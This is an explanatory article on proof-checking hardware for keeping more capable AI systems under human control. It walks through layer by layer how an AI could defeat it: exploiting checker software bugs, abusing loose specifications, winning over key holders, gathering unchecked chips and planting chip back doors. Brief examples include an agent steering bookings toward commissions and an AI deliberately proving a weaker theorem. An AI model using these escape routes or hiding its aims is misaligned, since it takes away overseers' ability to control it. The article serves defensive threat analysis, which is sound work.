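# Which levels of AI capability would defeat each layer of proof-checking hardware

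## How proof-checking hardware is meant to constrain an AI

Proof-checking hardware, or proof-gated hardware, is a secure device that lets a machine act only after verifying a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal rule. The machine could be a chip that runs AI programs, a drone, or a lab instrument that makes DNA. Some AI safety researchers propose using such devices to keep control of AI systems that are more capable than people and may work against them.

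In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro set out the best-known version. They doubted that alignment, the effort to train AI models to behave as people want, would be enough. Training may make a model safer, but it doesn't stop people from taking the model and retraining it for harm. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked within a week. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore wanted a control that would hold whatever the AI's aims were. Because a computation harms people only when it leads to some action in the world, and actions need machines, they proposed building the check into the machines.

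Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Checks could stop the plot at several points. The design software would release only designs with a proof of safety, the chips would refuse to run uncertified AI programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs (the chips that run most AI) and the factories and supply chains behind them. Omohundro later explained that AI chips matter so much because provably protecting them would let people put hard limits on how much computing power an AI gets and on its ability to copy itself.

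### Why a small program can check a clever proof

A formal proof is a list of lines in a fixed language. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few permitted rules. A program can check this one line at a time, without understanding what the proof is about.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. In a language with *k* symbols there are *k*ⁿ strings of length *n*, so every extra symbol in the string multiplies the number of candidates by *k*. Even with two symbols and a length of 100, there are more than 10³⁰ strings, and almost all of them are nonsense. Checking a proof takes far less computation. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is the checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics. It takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. It can check any proof in ZFC, the set theory that serves as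 a foundation for mainstream mathematics. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much easier to recognise than to find.

The proof checker in Tegmark's talk has 350 lines of code, and one that Omohundro cites elsewhere has 708. Either is short enough for one person to read in full, which is all the argument requires. Omohundro wrote in the comments on *provably safe ai*, a 2023 review of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, that a 350-line checker verifies all 40,000 MetaMath theorems in a few seconds.

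Because of this gap between finding and checking, an untrusted AI can search for the proof while a simple program written by people checks it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People need to understand the checker and the specification, the formal statement of the rule that the code must satisfy. They don't need to follow the proof, which may be far too long to read.

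In 2023, finding proofs was the weak part of this arrangement. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the level their plan needed. By late 2026, that objection is much weaker. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) cites language models that find formal proofs at scale, and presents a system in which an AI agent produces a proof for every action it takes.

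### Four terms

*Proof-carrying code* is software that comes with a formal proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. The computer scientist George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s, and it was first used to prove modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain mix-ups between kinds of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to much larger claims, because AI can now find proofs too complex for people to write.

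A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a specification before the action takes place. The name comes from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when set conditions hold. A provable contract is supposed to make the machine physically unable to breach the specification, whereas an ordinary contract relies on the threat of legal action to deter breaches.

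*Provably compliant hardware* is any physical device whose operation is governed by a provable contract. A GPU of this kind should run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specifications.

A *provable meta-contract* is a provable contract that governs how other provable contracts are created or changed. It might set a voting procedure for updates, or require every contract below it to respect local law. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a top-level meta-contract that encodes basic human values. Some mechanism like this is unavoidable because rules will need revising, but anyone who can satisfy a meta-contract's conditions can change what all the devices under it permit.

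The second definition is loose, because Tegmark and Omohundro allow a provable contract to check "cryptographic signatures, zero-knowledge proofs, proof-carrying code proofs, etc." A signature shows who approved something, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Neither need concern what a program will do. A device could therefore count as a provable contract without ever checking a proof of safety, although the strongest claims for the scheme all depend on such proofs.

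### The path of one request

Take a data centre whose chips may run only programs that never send data to an address outside an approved list. A request would go through these steps:

1. People write the rule as a specification and install it in the device.
2. An untrusted AI writes a program, together with a proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. The device combines the submitted program with the specification it already holds, and so forms the exact statement that needs proof. The AI has no say in this. If it could choose the statement, it could prove something true and irrelevant.
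4. The proof checker tests each line and confirms that the last one is the required statement.
5. If every line is valid, the chip runs that program and no other. If any line fails, nothing runs.

The AI may revise its proof and try again any number of times, but this does not help it prove a false statement, because a consistent logic contains no proof of one unless its axioms are already wrong about the program. The checking need not slow the chip down much. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the system record the proofs it has accepted, so that it checks each program only once.

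In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes a version of the same gate that checks actions one at a time. The AI submits each action with its own proof, and the contract carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out this version in detail, though in software. Their gate, the Airlock, is a sealed environment that holds an AI agent and controls every tool the agent can use.

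The running example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. That hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for 900 euros with a valid proof. The agent later follows a fraudulent email and tries to send the passport to a stranger's address, but this call fails too. The Airlock blocks the first booking and the passport call even though it cannot detect that the agent favored a hotel for its commission or that the email was fraudulent.

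The mathematics behind each decision is short. Let C(*s*) mean that a state *s* of the system satisfies the contract. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that a tool, given input *i* in state *s*, can lead to state *s′* during or after its operation. For every compliant starting state that fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove two things:

- for all *s′*, if D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) then C(*s′*);
- there is at least one *s′* for which D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds.

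The first condition means that nothing the tool might do breaks the contract. The second requires D to cover at least one outcome for every call. Without it, the first condition would hold trivially for a call with no covered outcome, and the call would pass with unknown effects. The protection depends on the accuracy of D, a model that people wrote. If a booking service can add a fee that the model leaves out, a valid proof will not prevent overspending.

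There is no settled answer to where the untrusted AI itself runs. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful programs on gated chips would generally not be neural networks, because a network's insides are too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would translate those methods into ordinary code that carries a proof. The LessWrong review points out that training a new network means running it many times before anyone has proved anything about it. So either some powerful chips stay outside the scheme, or each training run needs a proof that nothing can get out of it. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem by letting any model run and checking only its actions. Their guarantee therefore depends on the agent having no channel to the world except the gated tools.

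### What supporters claim, and how critics answer

Tegmark and Omohundro make very strong claims for the scheme. They write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." They also write that when a chip is under a provable contract, "the hardware can't run non-compliant code", and they compare this limit to the impossibility of perpetual motion. In his talk, Tegmark describes the harm as "impossible according to the laws of physics".

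Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find. The inference is sound for a machine that the axioms describe completely. In practice, as the LessWrong review notes, people will write specifications that are too strict or too lax and will search for proofs with limited computing power. A failure to find a proof may therefore be weak evidence of danger. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs, for their part, concern symbols and not the physical world.

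Omohundro has also stated the aim more narrowly, writing in an online discussion of systems that "adversaries in a specified class" provably cannot break. This version is easier to defend than the comparison with perpetual motion, but someone has to specify the class, and the guarantee doesn't cover an AI outside it.

Critics generally argue that an AI would bypass the proof check, an objection they can make without disputing the mathematics. The AI could get a forbidden program running without proving anything false if it bribed someone who holds a key, found a computer that has no checker, had new chips made, or persuaded the authorities to change the rule. One commenter on the LessWrong review asked what would stop someone from following the same procedure with a specification for a plane that flies into any building on command. The reviewer gave the strategy roughly a 50% chance of significantly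 reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how to get that coordination.

Competition makes the coordination harder. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, welcomes formally verified tools but argues that they are uncompetitive as a replacement for general AI. If so, anyone who can get a chip without a checker has a lasting reason to use it.

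Supporters and critics are closer on the facts than their slogans suggest, since Tegmark and Omohundro mention most of these problems themselves. Their paper touches on a weakness in every layer, meaning every part of the enforcement system whose failure could let an AI escape the rules. From the inside out, the layers are:

1. **The proof checker and its rules.** The checker has to reject every invalid proof, and the specification has to cover the harm that people fear. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the design of contract terms to take "enormous work".
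2. **The device.** This layer includes the chip, its built-in software and the casing around them. Their paper lists tamper detection as a research challenge and cites an attack in which a hidden component on a chip slowly charges up and opens a back door.
3. **People with access.** Somebody holds the keys, guards the building and repairs the machines. Tegmark and Omohundro think it likely that AI will be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail.
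4. **Existing computers.** These are ungated hardware, which runs programs without asking for a proof. The 2023 paper acknowledges that people with bad intentions can run open AI models on whatever machines they can get.
5. **New chips.** A factory that makes chips without a checker adds to the stock of ungated hardware, which is why the proposal extends to the factories.
6. **Rule-making institutions.** Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require proof checks from every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before they sell a medicine. They also warn that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its own government.

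The claim about provable impossibility applies most directly to the first layer. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend proof to the other layers by using formal models of hardware, sensors and governance, but in 2023 they listed those models as work to be done.

### What exists in late 2026

As of late 2026, no publicly known chip, drone or laboratory machine in use blocks its own actions until it has checked a proof of safety. The hardware designs closest to being built check simpler things.

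The most developed proposal is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits between an AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-resistant casing. It could require an unexpired licence for large computations, restrict where the chip operates, or cap the computing power used to train a model. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but several technical problems remain. They expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

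A chip can require a licence, compliance with a workload rule, or a proof before it runs a program. Checking any of these is often called "verification", but the three checks establish quite different things.

| Check | What the device tests | What a pass establishes | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Whether an authorised party signed a permission that is still valid | Someone with the right key approved the computation | FlexHEG design |
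| Workload rule | A measurable feature, such as total computing power or location | The computation stays within the limit | FlexHEG design |
| Proof of safety | Whether each step of a proof about the program or action is valid | The specification holds in every case that its model covers | The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues, in software |

Suppose a small program helps to design a dangerous virus. A licence check lets it through if the issuer approved it by mistake. A cap on computing power lets it through because the program needs very little. A proof check stops it only if the specification defines dangerous viruses well enough to cover this one. Of the three, only the proof check tests what the program does, and its rules are far harder to write.

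Supporters would also start with simple rules. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest AI programs that expire on a set date, chips that work only in certain places, and chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that whoever issues the tokens can shut the chips down. Omohundro expected the first implementations to be digital versions of safety rules that people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. Such rules could be useful well before anyone can specify "harm", but they would not justify claiming that a superintelligence is unable to do harm.

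The tools already in use are simpler still, and most of the interest in them comes from export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location verification as a key proposal against chip smuggling. The chip maker NVIDIA has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. NVIDIA's description of the tool includes nothing that makes a chip wait for permission before running a program.

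Another project, the Weight Custody Manifest, is a standard from the company OPAQUE that would tie AI models to particular machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

The Airlock is therefore the closest design to the 2023 proposal, because it checks a proof before every action. Ciliberto and colleagues have published its code, along with its definitions and theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time, what the system costs, or how often a contract matches what its parties meant. The Airlock runs on ordinary servers, and both parties confirm which software is running through remote attestation, a cryptographic report from the server's processor. Its guarantee therefore depends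 on that processor, which has not itself been proved secure.

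## How to rank an adversary and say when a layer has failed

Calling a chip secure means little without saying who might attack it. Supporters of proof-checking hardware often have a superintelligence in mind, while chip security engineers usually plan for a company or a government, so the two groups can call the same device secure and mean very different things. Security researchers already rank attackers on several scales, but those scales were made for people and organisations and need some changes to rank an AI.

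### Scales for human attackers

Much later work borrows its scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, studied how attackers might steal an AI model. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC):

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
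| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate; insiders also belong here |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

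Five security levels match the five classes. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop an OC3 attack. The assurance is weaker at the top, where SL5 means only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most OC5 attacks. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the three lower classes.

SL5 is still a goal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first set of requirements in March, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the companies would need to start now on secure buildings and better-protected chips, which take years. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* added a design for an SL5 data center that runs trained models. The design uses one-way data links, and formal verification for the most critical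 components.

Those plans aim to keep thieves out. Proof-checking hardware has a harder job, because the attacker may own the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, plan for that case. They distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only when the cheating is likely to escape notice, from an overt one, who breaks the rules openly. They then consider four uses of FlexHEG:

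- **Domestic regulation.** The adversary is an AI company acting covertly. Fear of whistleblowers would probably limit the plot to a few trusted employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.
- **Checking a treaty.** A state cheats covertly, perhaps with hundreds of specialists. It may have helped to design the hardware and planted a weakness in it.
- **Enforcing a treaty.** A state may cheat covertly or abandon the treaty in the open. In the second case it could put thousands of experts to work on the chips.
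- **Protecting AI systems.** An outsider or a rogue employee wants to steal a model, and the chip's owner is on the defenders' side.

FlexHEG's tamper-resistant casing has to do different things against covert and overt adversaries. A seal that reveals tampering may deter a covert adversary, such as a company that fears inspectors. It does not deter an overt one, such as a state that no longer cares who knows, so the device must disable itself before that attacker gets in.

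*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) mainly addresses the threat from a secret private project with $1 billion and strong hardware skills. This project has no clear place on RAND's scale, because it has the budget of an OC5 attacker but lacks the legal cover and decades of infrastructure that RAND includes in that class. A state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds, and may have helped make, is a harder case.

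*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for flaws in software and the logic of the rules. Well-funded private groups could also attack some chips physically, with equipment anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but Ansari thinks editing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for them. The more serious threat from a state is a back door planted during design or manufacture, which would reach every chip in a production run.

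### What these scales miss about AI

Headcount separates RAND's classes because skilled people are scarce. With enough chips, an AI that matches one specialist can run as thousands of copies, which can make more attempts. RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and Nevo and colleagues warn that the overall chance rises with the number of operations. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real figure could be much lower, because copies of one model share blind spots and early failures may alert the defenders.

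Copies of an AI model may also keep secrets better than employees do. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to involve few people because employees talk. A thousand copies of a model might never include a whistleblower, although they would leave logs and use a noticeable amount of computing power.

AI can also read code or test a software attack far more quickly than a human team, but it can't make a delivery arrive sooner, and winning someone's trust may still take months. Its speed therefore helps most on attack routes that are entirely digital, especially if a committee has to meet before the defenders can respond.

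The most obvious gap is physical, because the hobbyist in RAND's lowest class can walk into a building, look at a seal and carry out a disk, while an AI without a robot has to hire, persuade or deceive someone to do the same. But an AI that runs inside a data centre starts with access that an outsider might spend months trying to get. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat a misaligned AI, whose aims conflict with its developers', as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to help a great deal against one, but their first draft has no measures specifically for AI.

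RAND's scale is also cumulative, so an attacker in one class can do everything that attackers in the lower classes can. This is a reasonable simplification for organisations, which can hire people with the skills they lack. It poorly describes an AI that can prove hard theorems but can't do simple physical tasks, such as opening a door.

AI also changes the ranking of human attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make adversaries with few resources increasingly powerful. A lone professional with a strong AI may have an OC2 budget but some OC3 or OC4 abilities.

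### Five levels of AI capability

The levels below rank an AI by what it can do, with a rough human comparison where one exists.

| Level | Definition | Closest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier AI | The strongest AI systems in use in late 2026, which are far better at some tasks than at others | Depends on the task |
| Expert-level AI | AI that matches good human specialists in the field concerned, in remote work | One OC2 attacker for each copy |
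| Organisation-scale AI | Thousands of coordinated expert-level copies with money and months to spend | OC4 to OC5, without a state's existing infrastructure |
| Superhuman AI | AI clearly better than the best human teams in a named field | None |
| Physically limited adversary | An opponent that can do anything the laws of physics and mathematics allow | None |

Current frontier AI, the first level, refers to existing systems, while the other levels refer to abilities. Today's systems may already reach a higher level in a particular field. If they can complete a whole route (a way of defeating or avoiding a layer), that route belongs to the first level however advanced the skill involved, and defenders have to deal with it now.

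AI has moved ahead most clearly in mathematics, where current systems are already superhuman in some areas. In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level in about two years. As of late 2026, AI has passed that level and settled problems that had been open for decades.

Attacks on chips vary more in what they require. Looking for a flaw in a design file, or in the software that starts up a chip, can be done remotely and uses programming skills that current AI systems have. Altering a finished chip requires laboratory work. Petrie points out that the circuits on advanced AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. An AI that knew exactly where to cut would still need a better tool, spare chips to practise on and someone to operate the machine, and its ability to prove theorems would do little to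 help it get them.

How persuasive an attacker must be depends largely on the target. Language models can match people at changing opinions in short written conversations, but recruiting a technician over several months is much harder. The attacker may not need to be very good, though. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how feasible various attacks would be for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. The experts rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for all five, including amateurs. The study was about the theft of research ideas, which an employee can give away in a casual conversation. Getting a key holder to approve a forbidden program should be harder, particularly if a second person has to agree.

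A single overall rank for an AI would hide these differences. It makes more sense to ask what skill each step of a route requires, and at what level. The most demanding step sets the minimum for the whole route. A route that needs superhuman mathematics and an ordinary courier may be possible today, while one that needs a chip factory may not be, even if its mathematics is ordinary.

### When a route succeeds

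A route succeeds for an attacker at a given level if it meets two conditions:

- **C < V.** The cost of the route, *C*, is lower than its value to the attacker, *V*.
- **T < D.** The time the attacker needs, *T*, is shorter than the time the defenders need to detect the attack and stop it, *D*.

If the attacker lacks a necessary skill or kind of access and can't obtain it, *C* is infinite. If an attempt may fail, *C* is the average cost per success. An attempt that costs $2 million and works one time in ten has an average cost of $20 million per success, if the failures don't alert anyone. *D* includes the response as well as the alarm, so a sensor that nobody acts on gives no protection.

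A layer fails at the lowest level at which any route through it succeeds. The whole system fails at the lowest level at which any route succeeds:

L(system) = the minimum of L(*r*) over all routes *r*

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI wants to run a forbidden program that needs 1,000 chips, and success is worth $50 million to it. It could alter chips that have a checker, win over someone who holds a key, or gather ungated hardware. The defenders need six months to detect and stop either of the first two, and three months to stop the third.

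| Route | Current frontier AI | Expert-level AI | Organisation-scale AI | Superhuman AI in the main skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the chips (*D* = 6 months) | Cannot do it | $300m, 30 months: fails | $90m, 9 months: fails | $20m, 4 months: succeeds |
| Win over a key holder (*D* = 6 months) | Cannot do it | $4m, 9 months: fails | $6m, 4 months: succeeds | $2m, 1 month: succeeds |
| Gather ungated hardware (*D* = 3 months) | $70m, 5 months: fails | $30m, 2 months: succeeds | $30m, 1 month: succeeds | $20m, 2 weeks: succeeds |

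This system fails at expert-level AI, because an AI at that level can gather enough ungated hardware before anyone stops it. The chips fail only against an AI that is superhuman in chip engineering, but that doesn't raise the level at which the system fails, and neither would a perfect casing.

If the defenders sped up detection enough to find and shut down the ungated hardware within three weeks, neither expert-level nor organisation-scale AI would finish in time. The system would then hold against anything below organisation-scale AI, which could still win over a key holder in four months. To do better, the defenders would have to focus on the key holders.

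A route can also meet one condition and fail the other. Winning over a key holder costs an expert-level AI $4 million, far less than the prize, and fails only because it takes too long. If the value of success doubled to $100 million, current frontier AI could afford to gather ungated hardware but would still be two months too slow. Real costs and times are much less certain than these figures, so a realistic estimate for a route will often span two levels.

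### One device or a whole fleet

An attacker's goal determines how many devices they have to defeat. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data might take one compromised device, while escaping a licensing rule might take thousands or millions. Petrie's off-switch is designed for the second case. Its main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so an attacker who unlocked a handful would not have defeated it.

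The cost of attacking *n* devices is roughly *F* + *nc*, where *F* is the one-off cost of developing the attack and *c* is the cost of repeating it on each device. Physical editing has a high *c*. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security circuits on every chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. With 10,000 circuits on each chip, an attacker would have to disable more than 50 million circuits to unlock 10,000 chips.

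A software flaw may have a high *F* but a *c* close to zero, because the same attack works on every identical device. The same is true of a stolen key that can sign licences for the whole fleet, which is why Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve the use of a key.

AI probably reduces *F* much more than *c*. Finding a flaw is largely reading, reasoning and testing, which thousands of AI copies can share, while repeating a delicate physical operation takes equipment and manual labor. A capable AI would therefore tend to prefer a flaw that all the devices share, so resistance to physical editing is weak evidence that a fleet could withstand such an AI.

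Protecting most of a fleet of chips is enough only if the danger requires many chips, as large training runs do, at least with present methods. But Ansari cites work showing that models far below the usual computing thresholds can pose significant risks. If a dangerous program runs on one chip, a system that reliably protects 9,999 chips out of 10,000 has failed.

### Two standards of "secure enough"

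Omohundro's standard, which requires a proof of security against a specified class of attackers, is the stricter one. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro wrote that the right class depends on the circumstances. For a front door, it might be burglars with simple tools. For the most critical infrastructure, Omohundro would want proofs that hold against the physically limited adversary, meaning any agent that obeys the laws of physics, including the most powerful AI.

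Describing the class is difficult even for simple objects. Omohundro and Goldhaber proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A commenter asked whether a "pick" would include an electronic key that senses the inside of the lock and adjusts its own shape. Omohundro replied that a good design would keep all information about the correct key out of the part an attacker can reach. He also conceded that an adversary may attack the assumptions behind a proof. For example, an engineer's model of a steel beam no longer applies if someone has tampered with the steel during manufacture.

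Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubted the proposal, bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would have a verified design for the lock and at least three manufactured locks by the end of 2026. The supporter who accepted the bet later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. This is better evidence of a lack of effort than of impossibility, but the strictest standard remains untested on one of the simplest physical devices anyone has suggested.

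Petrie and Aarne set a lower standard, that a FlexHEG device should make circumvention cost more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances". Ansari similarly wants cheating to cost companies and private groups more than complying. For states, Ansari wants tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, which don't assume that every seal is unbreakable. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, set a higher standard, that the hardware's tamper protection should resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

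Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and credit it with making secret violations more costly. The precedent is weak because the treaty has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

The two standards treat the value of an attack differently. A proof that covers every attacker in a class makes *C* infinite for all of them, however much they want to succeed, but only for the routes it covers. A proof that nobody can open the casing won't stop someone who bribes a key holder. The cost standard can cover every route, including bribery, but the security it requires rises with the value of the attack. If the forbidden program becomes ten times as valuable, an unchanged device that was secure enough last year may no longer be.

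It is also harder to know what will deter an AI. A company considering cheating risks fines, prison sentences and lost customers, all of which add to *C*. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down may have little to lose from any of these. Defenders would then have to rely on making the attack itself slow, expensive or impossible.

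## The proof checker and the rules it checks

The innermost layer contains a proof checker and the specification it enforces. No amount of intelligence can beat a sound proof checker, because it rejects every attempt to prove something false. But people write the specification, and a clever AI can beat it by finding harmful actions that it permits.

### Why a sound checker holds at every level

A proof checker is sound if every statement it accepts follows from its axioms. Such a checker can be trusted because the axioms are true and each permitted rule turns true lines into another true line. So every line of an accepted proof is true, including the last, which is the statement the device required.

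This argument holds no matter who wrote the proof, even the physically limited adversary, because a false statement has no valid proof to find. It also holds for careless authors. As Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025), it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. No one will ever read all of it, but people only need to read the one-line statement of the theorem and trust the program that checked the proof.

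The argument assumes that the axioms are true and that the checker follows its own rules. If the axioms contradicted each other, every statement would have a proof, and the gate would open for anyone who found the contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Mathematicians trust ZFC because they have used it for a century without finding a contradiction. The device's designers can be more cautious and choose weaker axioms, because claims about a finite machine rarely need much more than arithmetic. If the chosen axioms are consistent, even an AI that is superhuman in mathematics cannot find a contradiction in them.

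Mistakes are more likely in the axioms that engineers add to describe a particular processor or tool. Two such axioms might conflict, which would again make everything provable. Engineers can avoid this by defining the processor inside the existing logic. A proper definition cannot introduce a contradiction, although it may still describe the processor incorrectly.

### What people must still trust

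The MetaMath checker is 300 lines of Python, but it depends on an interpreter, an operating system and the compilers that built them, which together run to millions of lines. A bug in any of these could make the checker accept an invalid proof. Because the AI chooses what to submit, it could send a file that exploits such a bug instead of attempting a real proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the observation that most software is full of bugs, which AI can now easily find and exploit. Current frontier AI could therefore defeat a checker that runs on ordinary software, even if the checker's logic is flawless.

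| What people must trust | What a fault could do | How engineers can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms of the logic | Make every statement provable | Choose a weak, well-studied logic |
| Model of the processor or tool | Make a valid proof irrelevant to the real machine | Test the model against real hardware |
| The checker's own code | Let an invalid step through | Keep it short, and run several independent checkers |
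| Compiler, interpreter and operating system | Change what the checker does | Verify the finished machine code, or do without them |
| Circuit design | Change what the checker does | Prove that the circuit follows the checker's rules |

In 2026 researchers made progress on removing the need to trust the compiler. A researcher at the security company zkSecurity uses AI agents to write programs directly in assembly code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and prove them correct in Lean, so there is no compiler to trust. The researcher had wanted to try this for about ten years, but writing the proofs by hand looked like too much work.

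Another approach starts from the finished program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about an entire program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The proof covers everything the program does as a Linux process, including the standard library code built into it. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Because it concerns the machine code itself, a compiler bug cannot undermine it.

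A proof checker is much smaller than most programs, so these methods should suit it well. Designers could go further and build it as a fixed circuit with no operating system. Tegmark and Omohundro note that chip makers were routinely using automated provers by 2000. People would then have to trust the axioms, the model of the circuit, the few hundred lines of rules, and whatever other checker verified this one. Relying on another checker is slightly circular, and using several checkers built by different teams would reduce the risk but not remove it. Whether the manufactured chip matches its design is a separate problem for the device layer.

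Partial verification can give false confidence. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a bug in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. The bug was in a lower layer of code that gives access to special processor instructions, and it made the library produce wrong outputs. Bhargavan (2026), writing for the library's makers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, explains that they state what they verify, against which specification, and what they trust. Symbolic Software considers it misleading to describe the bug as outside the verified part, since users got corrupted results either way. Proof-checking hardware has to be judged as a whole, including its unverified parts, because an attacker can choose which part to attack.

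People also make mistakes in the statements to be proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind a design called VEIL. A mistake in the trusted base had made one theorem weaker than the researchers intended. Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. An AI working against its overseers would have had reason to prove only the weaker one.

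### Keys and signatures rest on conjectures

The proof checker needs no secrets, but the device around it does, because it has to determine whose updates to the specification to accept, usually by checking a digital signature. If the device stores hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the programs it has already approved, it also relies on nobody being able to make two programs with the same hash.

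Tegmark and Omohundro present theoretical cryptography as the model for the security proofs they want. But proofs in that field are nearly always conditional. A typical one shows that nobody can forge a signature efficiently if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Nobody has proved that premise for any practical signature scheme. Doing so would also settle the open question of whether P differs from NP, by showing that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. A mathematical discovery could therefore make a signature forgeable even without a bug or a stolen key.

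In October 2026, AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a well-known conjecture about the hardness of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the ETH, there is a constant *c* above zero such that no algorithm can always finish in fewer than about 2ᶜⁿ steps.

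OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. The next day, Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for every constant *c* > 0, the running time is below 2ᶜⁿ once *n* is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Anthropic has a formal version of the result in Lean.

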